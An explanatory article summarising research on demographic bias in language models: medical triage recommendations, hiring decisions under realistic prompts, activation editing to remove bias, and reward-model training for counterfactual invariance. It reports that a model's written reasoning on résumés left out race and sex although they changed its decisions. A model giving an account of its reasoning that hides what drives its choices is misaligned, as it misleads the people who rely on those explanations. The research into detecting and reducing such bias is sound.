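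An earlier study by Omar and colleagues found larger differences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. Extra care is not necessarily a benefit, since an unnecessary procedure can do harm. The two studies cover different decisions, so finding no detectable bias in pain treatment does not contradict these results.

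### Realistic details and editing a model's internals

Most audits use short, simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with such prompts, added instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's interview rate for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points above its rate for White candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points.

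Asking these last three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but bias returned when the researchers also told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts contained few such details, so these results limit what their finding can show.

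The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and found no mention of either as a factor in its reasoning.

They therefore edited the models' activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each word, or part of a word, in a text. The method for race works as follows.

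1. Run the model on texts about Black and White people, and average its activations for each group.
2. Use the difference between the averages to find a direction u that represents race.
3. Find the point b halfway between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to that halfway point:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the groups' average positions are 2 and 4, the edit sets every activation's position to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The same procedure works for sex.

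In the four open models tested, this editing reduced the bias to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Editing also reduced a preference for candidates who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using texts that did not rely on college names. A name swap would miss this preference because it leaves the college unchanged. Editing requires access to a model's internals, so a company that can only send prompts to someone else's model cannot use it.

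### Training for stable answers

Yes-or-no audits can also miss bias in longer responses. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) analyses nearly a million model-written résumé summaries and finds that names affect how favourably a summary presents a candidate.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to prevent such differences during training. Developers often improve a language model by having it write several responses to each prompt, scoring them with a separate reward model, and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model tended to give identical responses higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. Ordinary training with this reward model made a small language model more helpful but widened the differences between groups.

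Their most successful method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in race or sex. For a pair about a female and a male patient, it works as follows.

1. Generate several responses to each prompt.
2. Rewrite the man's responses to refer to a woman, changing only words such as "he".
3. Score these and the woman's own responses under the female prompt, and compare the averages.
4. Do the same in reverse under the male prompt.
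5. Adjust the training rewards to shrink both gaps while still favouring helpful responses.

Scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt removes any bonus the reward model gives to everything written for one sex, so the remaining gap reflects differences between the responses themselves.

The trained model was about as helpful as the one trained in the ordinary way. Other language models judged its responses more consistent between groups than those from any other method tested. The differences between groups still grew during training, but more slowly. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal advice, because different responses can earn the same score. Training can also shrink a gap partly by making the better responses worse.

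The method also requires someone to decide when race or sex should matter. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled each by whether the answers should match, should differ or could do either. They applied the method only to pairs whose answers should match, which preserved the quality of responses that needed to take race or sex into account. They acknowledge that people can dispute the labels, and chose not to publish their evaluation criteria to avoid presenting those judgements as settled.
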